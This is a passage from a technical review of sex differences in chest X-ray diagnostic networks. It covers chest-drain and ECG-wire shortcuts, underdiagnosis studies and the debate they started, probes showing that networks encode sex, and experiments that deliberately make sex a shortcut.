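So the gap on NIH images appears even in networks that weren't trained on them. Something about the NIH test patients, their images or their labels makes the men easier to diagnose than the women. The networks may still contribute to the gap, because those trained on either hospital's data could share a flaw that might favour men only where the male and female patients differ in the relevant way. Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown factors specific to each dataset caused the gaps, and suggested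 investigating differences in recording quality, further label errors and other differences between the patients.

### Chest drains

The best candidate so far is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let air out of the chest. It is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, so it often appears in X-rays labelled pneumothorax. A network that learns to recognise drains can score well without recognising the disease. The drain is then a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

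Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this shortcut when a radiologist reviewed an NIH network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on up to 24,000 CheXpert images. The table gives the AUROC for pneumothorax, and its CheXpert figures are for networks trained on the largest set.

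| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Sick patients with a drain | Sick patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

This fault is serious for patients of either sex. A patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the networks do worst on the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that newer models trained on images together with text also do better when a drain is present.

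Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) made the link to the sex gap in *Slicing Through Bias*. They used slice discovery, an automatic search for groups of images on which a network does badly. It is meant for cases where nobody has recorded what the images in such a group have in common.

In their version, an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis compresses the network's feature vector to 128 numbers. A clustering program then groups images with similar numbers, separately for sick and healthy patients. The team rank the clusters by Brier score, the average of (score − label)², where the label is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. A sick patient who scores 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one who scores 0.3 adds 0.49. People then examine the best and worst clusters and try to work out how they differ.

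Olesen and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 networks for pneumothorax, trained on one image per patient with equal numbers of men and women. The best and worst clusters differed clearly in how many patients had drains. In both datasets and both sexes, the networks gave higher scores to patients with drains, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. Brier scores were worse for patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

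The team then compared how often men and women had drains, using labels from earlier studies for 3,543 NIH images and 972 CheXpert images.

| Patients with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These numbers could explain why the gap changes direction. Drains push patients' scores up. On NIH, sick men have drains more often than sick women do, which makes sick men easier to tell apart from healthy men. On CheXpert, sick men and sick women have drains about equally often, but healthy men have them more often than healthy women do. This makes healthy men harder to tell apart from sick men, so performance is better for women.

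Olesen and colleagues tested on CheXpert whether the drain shortcut contributes to the gap. With the natural distribution of drains, the difference in AUROC between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001). When they chose test patients so that drains were equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

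### How much drains explain

On NIH, the gap that started the search, the effect of drains looks smaller. Olesen and colleagues could not repeat the balancing test there, because the NIH drain labels covered only patients with a pneumothorax. But a rough estimate is possible. AUROC is an average over pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so for a mixed group of sick patients it is the weighted average of the values with and without a drain. With the values of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and the drain rates above, this gives

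men: 0.495 × 0.94 + 0.505 × 0.77 = 0.854

women: 0.428 × 0.94 + 0.572 × 0.77 = 0.843

The estimated difference is about 0.01, while Weng and colleagues describe the gaps in their NIH tests as large. The estimate assumes that a drain helps the network equally in both sexes and that the drain rates are right. The rates are doubtful because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their NIH test set, far more than the 43 to 50% in the table. The lower rates come from labels by two data scientists who had studied guidelines but had no medical training. Their labels agreed well with a radiologist's, but Cheplygina and colleagues kept only the images on which both were certain, so the sample may not represent the whole collection. Unless the true difference in drain rates is much larger, something else probably contributes to the NIH gap. Olesen and colleagues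 mention one possibility, that the patients in the best and worst clusters also differed in which other diseases they had.

The CheXpert result depends on fewer than a thousand images with drain labels, so the difference could be real even though it was not statistically significant. Even a perfect balancing test would not prove that the network relies on the drain. For example, drains may be more common in patients with a large pneumothorax, which is easier to detect. Petersen, who also worked on the Danish studies, and colleagues accept this objection and say that proof requires changing only the drain.

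Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, tried this with an image generator that adds a drain to an NIH X-ray or removes one. They trained three networks on sets in which 100, 75 or 50% of the pneumothorax patients had drains. Adding a drain raised the average score by 0.22, 0.10 and 0.02 respectively, so the networks responded to the drain, and more strongly when it had been a better clue in training. Removing a drain changed the average score by at most 0.04. This smaller effect is hard to interpret because the generator may leave traces of the old drain or accidentally alter signs of disease. The researchers did not analyze men and women separately.

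Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues reported results by sex, and these fit the drain explanation fairly well. In two of their three test sets, the sick patients either all had drains or all lacked them, and no healthy patients had them. Men therefore could not benefit from having drains more often, and AUROCs were generally higher for women, even on NIH. But each test set had only 600 images, and the team thought the pattern needed further investigation.

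### ECG wires

Olesen and colleagues also ran their search on networks that diagnose atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. In the clusters, they noticed the wires of electrocardiogram (ECG) monitors, which record the heart's activity. They labeled 100 images from each of the four extreme clusters by hand.

| Images with ECG wires | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
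| Patients without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The networks seem to treat the wires as a sign of atelectasis, perhaps because doctors monitor sicker patients more closely and these patients are more likely to have a collapsed lung. It is only a hypothesis that this explains the sex gap in atelectasis, because the team give no figures for how often men and women have wires and did not repeat the balancing test.

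Drains and wires are easy to see once someone knows to look for them, but Olesen and colleagues warn that other shortcuts may be invisible to people. Slice discovery may also miss some shortcuts. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make a network ignore variations that don't help with the diagnosis. A subtle difference in how an image was taken might therefore lower accuracy without showing up in the feature vectors that the clustering program uses.

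### Newer networks

Two studies from 2026 raise the question of whether the NIH gap still exists. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a model that had learned from X-rays and reports. On NIH, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without, with no notable difference between men and women. A network that depends so little on drains should also have only a small sex gap due to them. However, software had produced the drain labels for the healthy patients, and when the team checked five of these images, three were labeled incorrectly. Such errors could hide part of the drain effect.

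In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public models. None had a significant sex difference in AUROC on NIH, CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, 8 of the 54 classifiers they could test had one. Seven of these eight detected an enlarged heart, and all seven had a higher AUROC in women, by 0.023 to 0.036.

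Differences in statistical method may explain part of the contrast with earlier work. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients, each with all of their images, to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. They also shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining difference between groups was due to chance. On the shuffled data, a test that treated every image as independent found a "significant" difference in AUROC 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the test that resampled patients. Some published gaps may have arisen from treating images as independent, although Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by using one image per patient.

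Lotfinia and colleagues stress that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance. Averaged over hospitals, a sex difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.035 to be significant, even before they corrected for the number of tests. A gap of 0.01, the rough estimate for drains on NIH, would have been too small to detect.

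## Sick women declared healthy

A hospital that uses a network to prioritize patients needs a yes or no for each one. At a fixed threshold, a network with the same AUROC in both sexes can still miss more disease in one of them. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and a team from Toronto and MIT measured such errors in two studies. *CheXclusion* (2020) compared sensitivity for each disease. The second study, published in *Nature Medicine* in December 2021, measured how often networks declared sick patients healthy and started a dispute about what such measurements can show.

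### Sensitivity, disease by disease

For *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on each of three datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH) and on all three combined, with 707,626 images and the eight labels the datasets share. They used the same thresholds for all patients and chose them to maximize the F1 score, which is high only if the network detects most cases and most of its positive results are right. The table gives the difference in sensitivity between men and women in percentage points, regardless of which sex did better.

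| Dataset | Average over all labels | Smallest | Largest | Diseases with lower sensitivity in women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.2 | 1.1 (fluid in the lungs) | 15.1 (widened heart and central chest) | 10 of 13 |
| CheXpert | 6.2 | 0.0 (fluid in the lungs) | 13.9 (consolidation) | 7 of 13 |
| NIH | 19.0 | 0.1 (mass) | 39.3 (enlarged heart) | 8 of 14 |
| Combined | 4.5 | 0.1 (fluid around the lungs) | 10.5 (pneumonia) | 4 of 7 |

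The averages are large, especially for NIH, partly because of noise. They ignore the direction of each difference, so random errors push them up instead of cancelling out. The NIH test set was about a sixth the size of the MIMIC-CXR one, and some of its diseases are rare. For emphysema, the gap between the best and worst age groups on NIH was 100 percentage points, so the network caught every case in one age group and none in another. This is very unlikely unless the groups contained very few cases. The study's margins of error don't account for the small number of cases, because they come from five training runs tested on the same patients.

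The last column shows that women did worse on more than half of the diseases in every dataset, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe them as the less favoured sex throughout. But 7 of 13 and 4 of 7 are as close to an even split as an odd number of diseases allows. The 10 of 13 in MIMIC-CXR is stronger evidence, though 13 coin tosses would give at least ten heads about 5% of the time. The evidence for a consistent disadvantage is therefore fairly weak outside MIMIC-CXR.

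The team also tested whether sensitivity for a disease was higher in groups that supplied more of its cases. Of 33 such correlations, six were significant after correction for the number of tests, and none of these concerned sex. In NIH, women supply 45% of the cases of consolidation, nodules and pneumothorax, yet the sex gaps in sensitivity were 15.5, 7.9 and −4.7 percentage points, respectively. The negative gap means that the network detected pneumothorax in a larger share of the women who had it than of the men. Weng and colleagues found a higher AUROC for men on the same disease and dataset. They used one image per patient, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but together the results show how much a conclusion about bias can depend on the measure.

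Training on the combined data gave the smallest gaps, and the team suggest that mixing data from different hospitals reduces bias from data collection. But the combined figure covers eight labels instead of fourteen and comes from a much larger test set, and both differences could shrink the average gap without any change in fairness.

Gaps by age were larger than gaps by sex, averaging from 21.5 points in the combined data to 41.3 in NIH. In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap was 22.6 points by race and 10.0 by insurance. Hispanic patients fell below the median group on 9 of 13 diseases, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, did so on 10 of 13. The gaps by age, race and insurance compare the best and worst of several groups, so chance alone would tend to make them larger than a gap between two groups.

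### A false "no finding"

The second study looked at a single label. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used the same design and asked how often the network reported "No Finding" for patients whose labels included a disease:

underdiagnosis rate in group g = Pr(network reports "No Finding" | labeled with a disease, group g)

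The researchers chose this error because of its effect on triage, when a hospital decides which patients need attention first. A patient diagnosed with the wrong disease still sees a doctor, who can use other symptoms to correct the mistake, but a sick patient declared healthy goes to the back of the queue and may get no treatment.

The underdiagnosis rate was higher in women than in men in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined data. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues reported in *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study, that the difference in CheXpert was slight. In NIH, men had the higher rate. They point out that NIH is unusual because its hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and its labels cover fewer of the shared diseases. Patients under 20 had the highest rate of any age group in MIMIC-CXR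 and in the combined data. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid also had higher rates than others.

Sick patients who belonged to two of these groups were often more likely to be declared healthy than those who belonged to one. In MIMIC-CXR, the network declared sick Hispanic women healthy more often than sick white women, and the highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. The team names Black women among the groups most at risk, but the smallest of these combined groups were not consistently the worst served. The comparisons by race and insurance leave out many of the less sick patients, because MIMIC-CXR lacks this information for about 100,000 images from people whom the hospital saw only in the emergency department.

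A later kind of model shows the same pattern. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it underdiagnosed women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more than others, and Black women at an even higher rate. On PadChest, the Spanish collection, the rate of missed disease differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

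Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labeled. The model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists', including the gap between Black women and white men. Because the labels came from radiologists, errors in automatic labeling can't fully explain the model's gaps. But the p-values are hard to believe. For one finding, Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻¹³¹ for the comparison by sex, far smaller than 666 images could support, probably because they treated 1,000 resamples of the same images as new data.

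### How one threshold produces two error rates

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. A network that missed more disease in women simply because it was less accurate for them would probably also raise more false alarms in healthy women. The team concluded that the network was selectively classifying the underdiagnosed groups as healthy, not just making more random mistakes.

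The same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are higher overall and everyone has the same threshold. A difference in how common disease is can raise them. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a patient is healthy have two parts:

log-odds given image and sex = log-odds for that sex + evidence from the image

In MIMIC-CXR, 42.6% of women's images and 37.1% of men's are labeled "No Finding". The log-odds of that label are −0.30 for women and −0.53 for men, so a well-calibrated network that can infer sex from the image adds 0.23 more to a woman's "No Finding" score than to a man's. Chest X-ray networks can infer sex, as the next section explains.

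To work out the effect on errors, we assume that the evidence from the image follows bell curves and is equally informative in both sexes. We set the AUROC to 0.868, the value *CheXclusion* reports for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR. We also assume that every label is right and that the threshold is 0.40, close to the one that maximises F1.

| Calculated result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.868 | 0.868 |
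| Sick patients declared healthy | 19% | 24% |
| Healthy patients flagged as sick | 24% | 20% |
| Patients declared healthy who are sick | 30% | 28% |

This imaginary network reads women's and men's X-rays equally well, yet the share of sick people it misses is about 4 percentage points higher among women. The last row shows the opposite pattern because a larger share of the women are healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their real networks, where a "No Finding" result was more likely to be wrong for a man than for a woman.

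The same reasoning fits some of the other results. In CheXpert, the share of images labeled "No Finding" is almost equal, at 10.2% for women and 9.9% for men, and the difference in underdiagnosis was slight. Age should matter much more than sex, because in MIMIC-CXR 63.4% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the label, compared with 22.9% from patients over 80. This difference shifts the log-odds of the label by 1.77, more than seven times the shift for sex. The same reasoning would also explain why groups defined by two attributes fare worse, since the shifts add up if each attribute is separately associated with better health.

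Tests on real networks support the idea that thresholds matter more than ranking. Sutariya and Petersen found in *meval* (2025) that error rates for the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR differed significantly by race at a shared threshold, while AUROC did not. Lotfinia and colleagues found almost no significant sex differences in AUROC, but false alarms at a shared threshold differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of 117 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 on CheXpert and none of 54 on NIH. The sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed disease in 102 of the MIMIC-CXR classifiers and 87 of the CheXpert classifiers, compared with about 59 expected by chance in each dataset. Their classifiers detect specific findings, so the results may not carry over exactly to "No Finding".

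### The dispute in *Nature Medicine*

In 2022 the journal published two letters about the underdiagnosis study. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study's design could not show that the networks were biased. They wrote that unequal error rates could come from differences between patient groups in age and other characteristics, in how common disease is, and in how accurately doctors diagnose it.

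For the first two, the researchers made essentially the argument in the table above. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of images from white women and 9% from Asian and Black women have the "No Finding" label. Under 40, the figures are 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to give unequal error rates when groups differ like this. A developer could correct that by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, because the same signs still indicate disease in every group. All three also worked on *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), where balancing the test set by race, age and disease rate reduced some of the differences in error rates.

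Biased diagnosis is a harder problem. If doctors overlook disease more often in women, the same image may be labeled with a disease for a man and "No Finding" for a woman. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split their data at random, so any such bias is in the test labels too. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 women are sick and that doctors recorded 60 of them as healthy. A network that copied the doctors would have a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, although it had declared 60 sick women healthy. A network that detected disease in all 600 would appear to have raised 60 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such data can make an unfair network look fair and a fair one look unfair. They don't claim that the networks in Seyyed-Kalantari's study were fair.

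Judging a fair network by biased labels would produce extra false alarms in women, but the study found fewer in most of its data, so this alone can't explain the published results. Biased labels also affect training, because they increase the share of women labeled healthy. A network that can infer sex will then score women as more likely to be healthy, just as it would if women really were healthier. The error rates look the same whether the network is rightly accounting for a real difference in health or has learned to repeat doctors' mistakes.

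In the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounding factors, meaning other differences between the groups, before they attribute a gap to group membership. Lotfinia and colleagues accounted for some of these factors, and the effect depended on the attribute. Within hospitals, the false alarm rate differed significantly by type of insurance in 116 of 117 classifiers. Most patients with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, are over 60, and when the team compared patients only within age bands, the number fell to 18. The sex difference remained significant in at least 101 classifiers even when the team compared men and women of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same type of X-ray view. So age probably explains much of the insurance gap but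 not the sex gap.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters in the same journal. They had already addressed several of the points in their 2021 article. There they argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is less common in one group, because a patient whose disease the network misses is harmed whatever the reason. They also doubted that separate thresholds are a good remedy, because the hospital would have to know each patient's group, small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately, and reducing missed disease in one group would raise its false alarms.

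The first argument gives a fair reason to think that the gap can do harm even when it results from a difference in disease rates. In the calculated example, a sick woman is more likely than a sick man to be sent away. But this doesn't show that the network reads women's images less well, or that equal rates of missed disease would be better. With calibrated scores and one threshold, a man and a woman with the same estimated risk get the same result. To equalise the rates of missed disease, the hospital would have to flag women at a lower estimated risk than men, and more healthy women would face unnecessary tests.

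Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain the biases of clinical care, and they suggest that the networks amplify these biases. To show amplification, they would need to know how often doctors missed disease in each group, which can't be determined from the labels. Finding more missed disease and fewer false alarms in a group doesn't show amplification either, since healthier patients or biased labels could also produce that pattern.

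### Checking the labels

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the underdiagnosis study, tested some of the labels directly by having a radiologist check 1,200 reports labelled "No Finding". The sample had about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnic group (white, Black and other). The radiologist read only the text of each report, without the X-ray or any other information about the patient.

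The error rate, 35.9% overall, did not differ significantly between men and women, between ethnic groups or between combinations such as Black women and white men. But it did differ by age, and was highest in patients over 80 and lowest in those aged 18 to 40. In later work reported in AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, researchers compared four labeling programs with the judgements of three radiologists, using 692 MIMIC-CXR images and 3,665 from Indiana University. All four programs did poorly in patients over 80, according to EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*.

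With about 600 reports per sex, the check could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points between men and women. Such a difference would matter mainly for false alarms, which researchers count among patients labeled healthy. If a network flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 35.9% of the "healthy" patients are actually sick, its measured false alarm rate is

0.641 × 10% + 0.359 × 80% = 35%

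Most of these apparent false alarms would be correct detections. If the labels were 5 points less accurate for one sex, the measured rate for that sex would rise by another 3.5 points with no change in the network.

The check is less informative about underdiagnosis itself, because researchers count underdiagnosis among patients labeled with a disease, and the radiologist did not review any of those reports. The calculation leaves out sick patients with a false "No Finding" label, even if the network also declares them healthy. The true number of missed patients could therefore be much higher than the measured number in both sexes. The radiologist also saw only the reports, so the check could find mistakes by the software but not disease that the original doctor had overlooked.

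Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on doctors' opinions by using patient outcomes. They linked 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays to records of deaths and length of stay, and checked whether the same "No Finding" score corresponded to the same outcomes in each group. They describe differences by age and for patients of "other" ethnicity, but not by sex. Their data also provide indirect evidence about whether the women were healthier. In this subset, 31.5% of women's X-rays and 28.8% of men's were labeled "No Finding". Of the women's X-rays, 6.4% came from stays that ended in death, compared with 7.7% of the men's, and 69.6% came from stays of ten days or less, compared with 63.9% of the men's. Deaths and long stays have many causes besides lung disease, but these figures suggest that the higher share of "No Finding" labels in women partly reflects better health, and that at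 least some of the gap in underdiagnosis would remain if every label were correct.

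## Networks that can tell a patient's sex, and what happens at a new hospital

A network can treat women as more likely to be healthy only if it can tell from the image which patients are women. Chest X-ray networks can do this without being trained to. It is harder to find out whether they use this information to diagnose. This matters most when a network moves to another hospital, because a link between sex and disease in the training data may not hold there.

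### Reading sex from a disease network

Researchers test for this information with a probe. They take a network trained to diagnose disease and freeze its filters, so that each X-ray still produces the same feature vector z. They then replace the disease output with a new one of the same form and train only its weights and constant, using recorded sex as the label. The AUROC of the new output measures how well it distinguishes women from men.

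*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the probe to DenseNet-121 networks. It is the journal version of the 2021 paper by the London team who later criticised the underdiagnosis study. The study used 127,118 images from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, all from patients recorded as white, Asian or Black. On CheXpert, the probe predicted sex with an AUROC above 0.90.

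Newer models give similar results. Yang and colleagues probed CheXzero, the model trained on X-rays and reports, with 480 MIMIC-CXR images and got an AUROC of 0.92 for sex. Three radiologists who looked at the same images could also judge sex fairly well, but they were barely better than chance at judging race.

### Information that is present but not used

A high AUROC for sex shows that the features encode the patient's sex, but not that the disease output depends on that information. A toy example with two features and four patients shows the difference.

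| Patient | Features (z₁, z₂) | Sex output: z₁ − z₂ | Disease output A: z₁ + z₂ | Disease output B: 0.5z₁ + 1.5z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick woman | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sick man | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Healthy woman | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy man | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The sex output separates the women from the men perfectly. Output A still gives the same score to a man and a woman in the same state of health, because the differences in their features cancel out. Output B scores each man two points higher than the woman in the same state of health. At a threshold of 3.5, B detects the sick man but misses the sick woman, while A detects both. A probe can't be used to distinguish A from B, because it uses only the features, which are identical for both.

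Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes and compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe can't read sex from the features, the disease output isn't using it, but if it can, the output may or may not be using it.

They showed the problem by probing networks that could not have learned to diagnose women differently from men. The AUROC for sex was again above 0.90 for a network trained only on everyday photographs and for a disease network trained only on men. It was well above chance even for a network with random weights. Male and female chests look different enough in X-rays that almost any set of filters preserves the difference.

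### Looking for signs that a network uses sex

Glocker and colleagues therefore tried several other tests, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the feature vectors vary most. If the directions that separate sick patients from healthy ones also separated men from women, the disease output would probably depend on sex. In a sample of 3,000 CheXpert patients, men and women did not differ significantly along any of the first four directions. They also did not differ significantly in their scores for "No Finding" or for fluid around the lungs.

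For comparison, the team trained another network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time. The largest direction of variation then corresponded to sex, and the second, at right angles to it, mostly to disease. Disease AUROCs stayed within about 0.01 of the original network's. Since training the network to predict sex and race did not help it detect disease, the researchers suggest that neither is informative for that task in these data. They also warn that their plots could miss weak links.

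This second network's error rates deserve more attention than they get in the article. The table shows the share of sick patients that each network classified as healthy. The team set each threshold so that this share was 20% across all patients.

| Network | CheXpert, women | CheXpert, men | MIMIC-CXR, women | MIMIC-CXR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for disease on the same dataset | 20% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
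| Same network, resampled test set | 20% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Trained for disease on the other dataset | 21% | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Trained for disease, sex and race on the same dataset | 23% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

On CheXpert, training the network to recognise sex coincided with a gap of 5 percentage points that disadvantaged women, although its AUROCs for the two sexes remained almost equal. Its "No Finding" scores also differed significantly between men and women. On MIMIC-CXR, the same change in training coincided with a smaller gap. So, at least in these two comparisons, a network that encodes sex more strongly can have a larger or smaller gap.

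The second row comes from a test of whether differences between patients explain the gaps. The team resampled the test images, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. This removed much of the racial gap in the "No Finding" label. The share of sick Black patients declared healthy fell from 23% to 20% on CheXpert and from 25% to 21% on MIMIC-CXR. But after resampling, sensitivity for fluid around the lungs on CheXpert was still 72% in Black patients, compared with 78% in white patients and 80% in Asian patients.

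Resampling didn't change the results for sex in the table, but it was designed to make the racial groups comparable, not the sexes. If the women in MIMIC-CXR were healthier than the men before resampling, they probably still were afterwards. The test therefore can't show whether the small sex gap in MIMIC-CXR comes from the network or from differences between the male and female patients.

### A correlation across many networks

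A different approach is to train many networks and check whether those that encode sex more strongly also have larger sex gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did this on a large scale in *Nature Medicine*. They trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of

- four labels (no finding, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and enlarged heart)
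- four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together)
- six training methods
- twelve settings, such as the learning rate
- three random starting points.

The six methods were standard training and five corrections. ReSample and GroupDRO count some groups more heavily during training. DANN and CDANN use adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal a patient's group. The fifth correction averages the network's weights over the course of training. For the "No Finding" label, the team measured the gap between groups in the share of sick patients declared healthy. For the three diseases, it measured the gap in the share of cases missed.

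The more easily a probe could read a patient's group from a network, the larger the network's gaps tended to be. The correlation was R = 0.59 (p = 0.0023) for pneumothorax and sex, and higher for other combinations of label and group, such as 0.82 for "No Finding" and age. The team also trained networks on fourteen labels at once and found a significant positive correlation for every combination of label and group, so the published examples are probably not just a lucky selection.

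The correlation for sex is still fairly uncertain. A correlation of 0.59 with that p-value implies only about 24 data points, although the design includes 216 networks for pneumothorax and sex. With 24 independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.80. Differences in how well sex can be read account for roughly a third of the variation in the gap (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

Such a correlation doesn't show that encoding sex causes the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a network may encode a characteristic without using it. The training settings could affect both the encoding and the gap. Suppose that one learning rate preserves more detail from the image. Sex would be easier to read from the network's features, and the network might also rely more on chest drains, which men and women in some datasets have at different rates. Removing sex from the features would then leave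 the gap in place. The gap could also cause the encoding, since a network that has learned to score men and women differently must encode something related to sex.

The corrections offer somewhat better evidence, because adversarial training deliberately changes what the network encodes. Within MIMIC-CXR, several of the five methods narrowed gaps with little loss of AUROC. For example, with standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap. But GroupDRO reweights groups rather than directly removing information about them, so a correction's success doesn't prove that the encoded information caused the gap.

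For "No Finding", networks with smaller sex gaps in missed disease tended to have larger sex gaps in calibration (R = −0.73). Such a conflict is expected from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem when disease rates differ. Fairer networks also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a measure of how many flagged patients have the condition.

Sex gaps were smaller in the two other kinds of image the team studied. In photographs of the retina, the share of eye disease missed differed by 3 percentage points between the sexes, compared with 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. In skin photographs, the gaps by sex and by age were both below 2 points.

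### Making sex a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can show that sex can become a shortcut by changing how well it predicts disease in the training data and observing the effect on the network. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) did this with photoacoustic images in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*. A photoacoustic scanner sends light into the body and records the sound the tissue gives off in response, which can reveal how much oxygen the blood carries. The images showed the calf muscles of 147 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the limbs.

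Each training set had 24 women and 24 men, and half of these 48 people were sick. The sets differed only in how many of the sick people were women.

| Ratio of sick men to sick women | Healthy women | Sick women | Healthy men | Sick men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| All sick people are men | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

In the last row, every man is sick and every woman is healthy. The disease labels are then identical to the sex labels, so nothing in the training data indicates which of the two the network is supposed to learn. All four training sets have equal numbers of men and women, so a developer who checked only those numbers would see no problem.

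For each ratio, Knopp and colleagues trained ten networks and combined them. The networks trained on the first mix performed about equally well on all four kinds of test set. Those trained on the last mix did well when the test patients had the same pattern, but their AUROC was 0.21 lower when disease was equally common in both sexes. A hospital that tested such a network only on patients like those in its training set would greatly overestimate how well it detects disease. As the training data became more skewed, missed disease generally shifted towards women.

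The distance between men's and women's feature distributions, measured along the two main directions of variation, also grew from 2.1 after balanced training to 6.2 after training on the most skewed set. The distance between the distributions of sick and healthy people hardly changed (4.1 and 3.8).

The experiment changed the link between sex and disease while keeping the numbers of people constant, so it is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation across trained networks. However, the test pool had only 40 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the balanced disease network's AUROC ran from 0.60 to 0.94. The most skewed mix is also far more extreme than ordinary hospital data.

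The team is less convincing in treating one result as evidence of shortcut learning. They froze the balanced disease network and trained a new output for sex, which reached an AUROC of 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 of a network trained for sex from the start. But sex did not predict disease in the balanced training set, and the network still performed well when the disease rates of men and women changed. This seems to be another case where the features encode sex but the diagnosis does not depend on it.

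Like sex, the scanner is a possible shortcut in these images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, covers bias that comes from the scanner.

### From California to Boston

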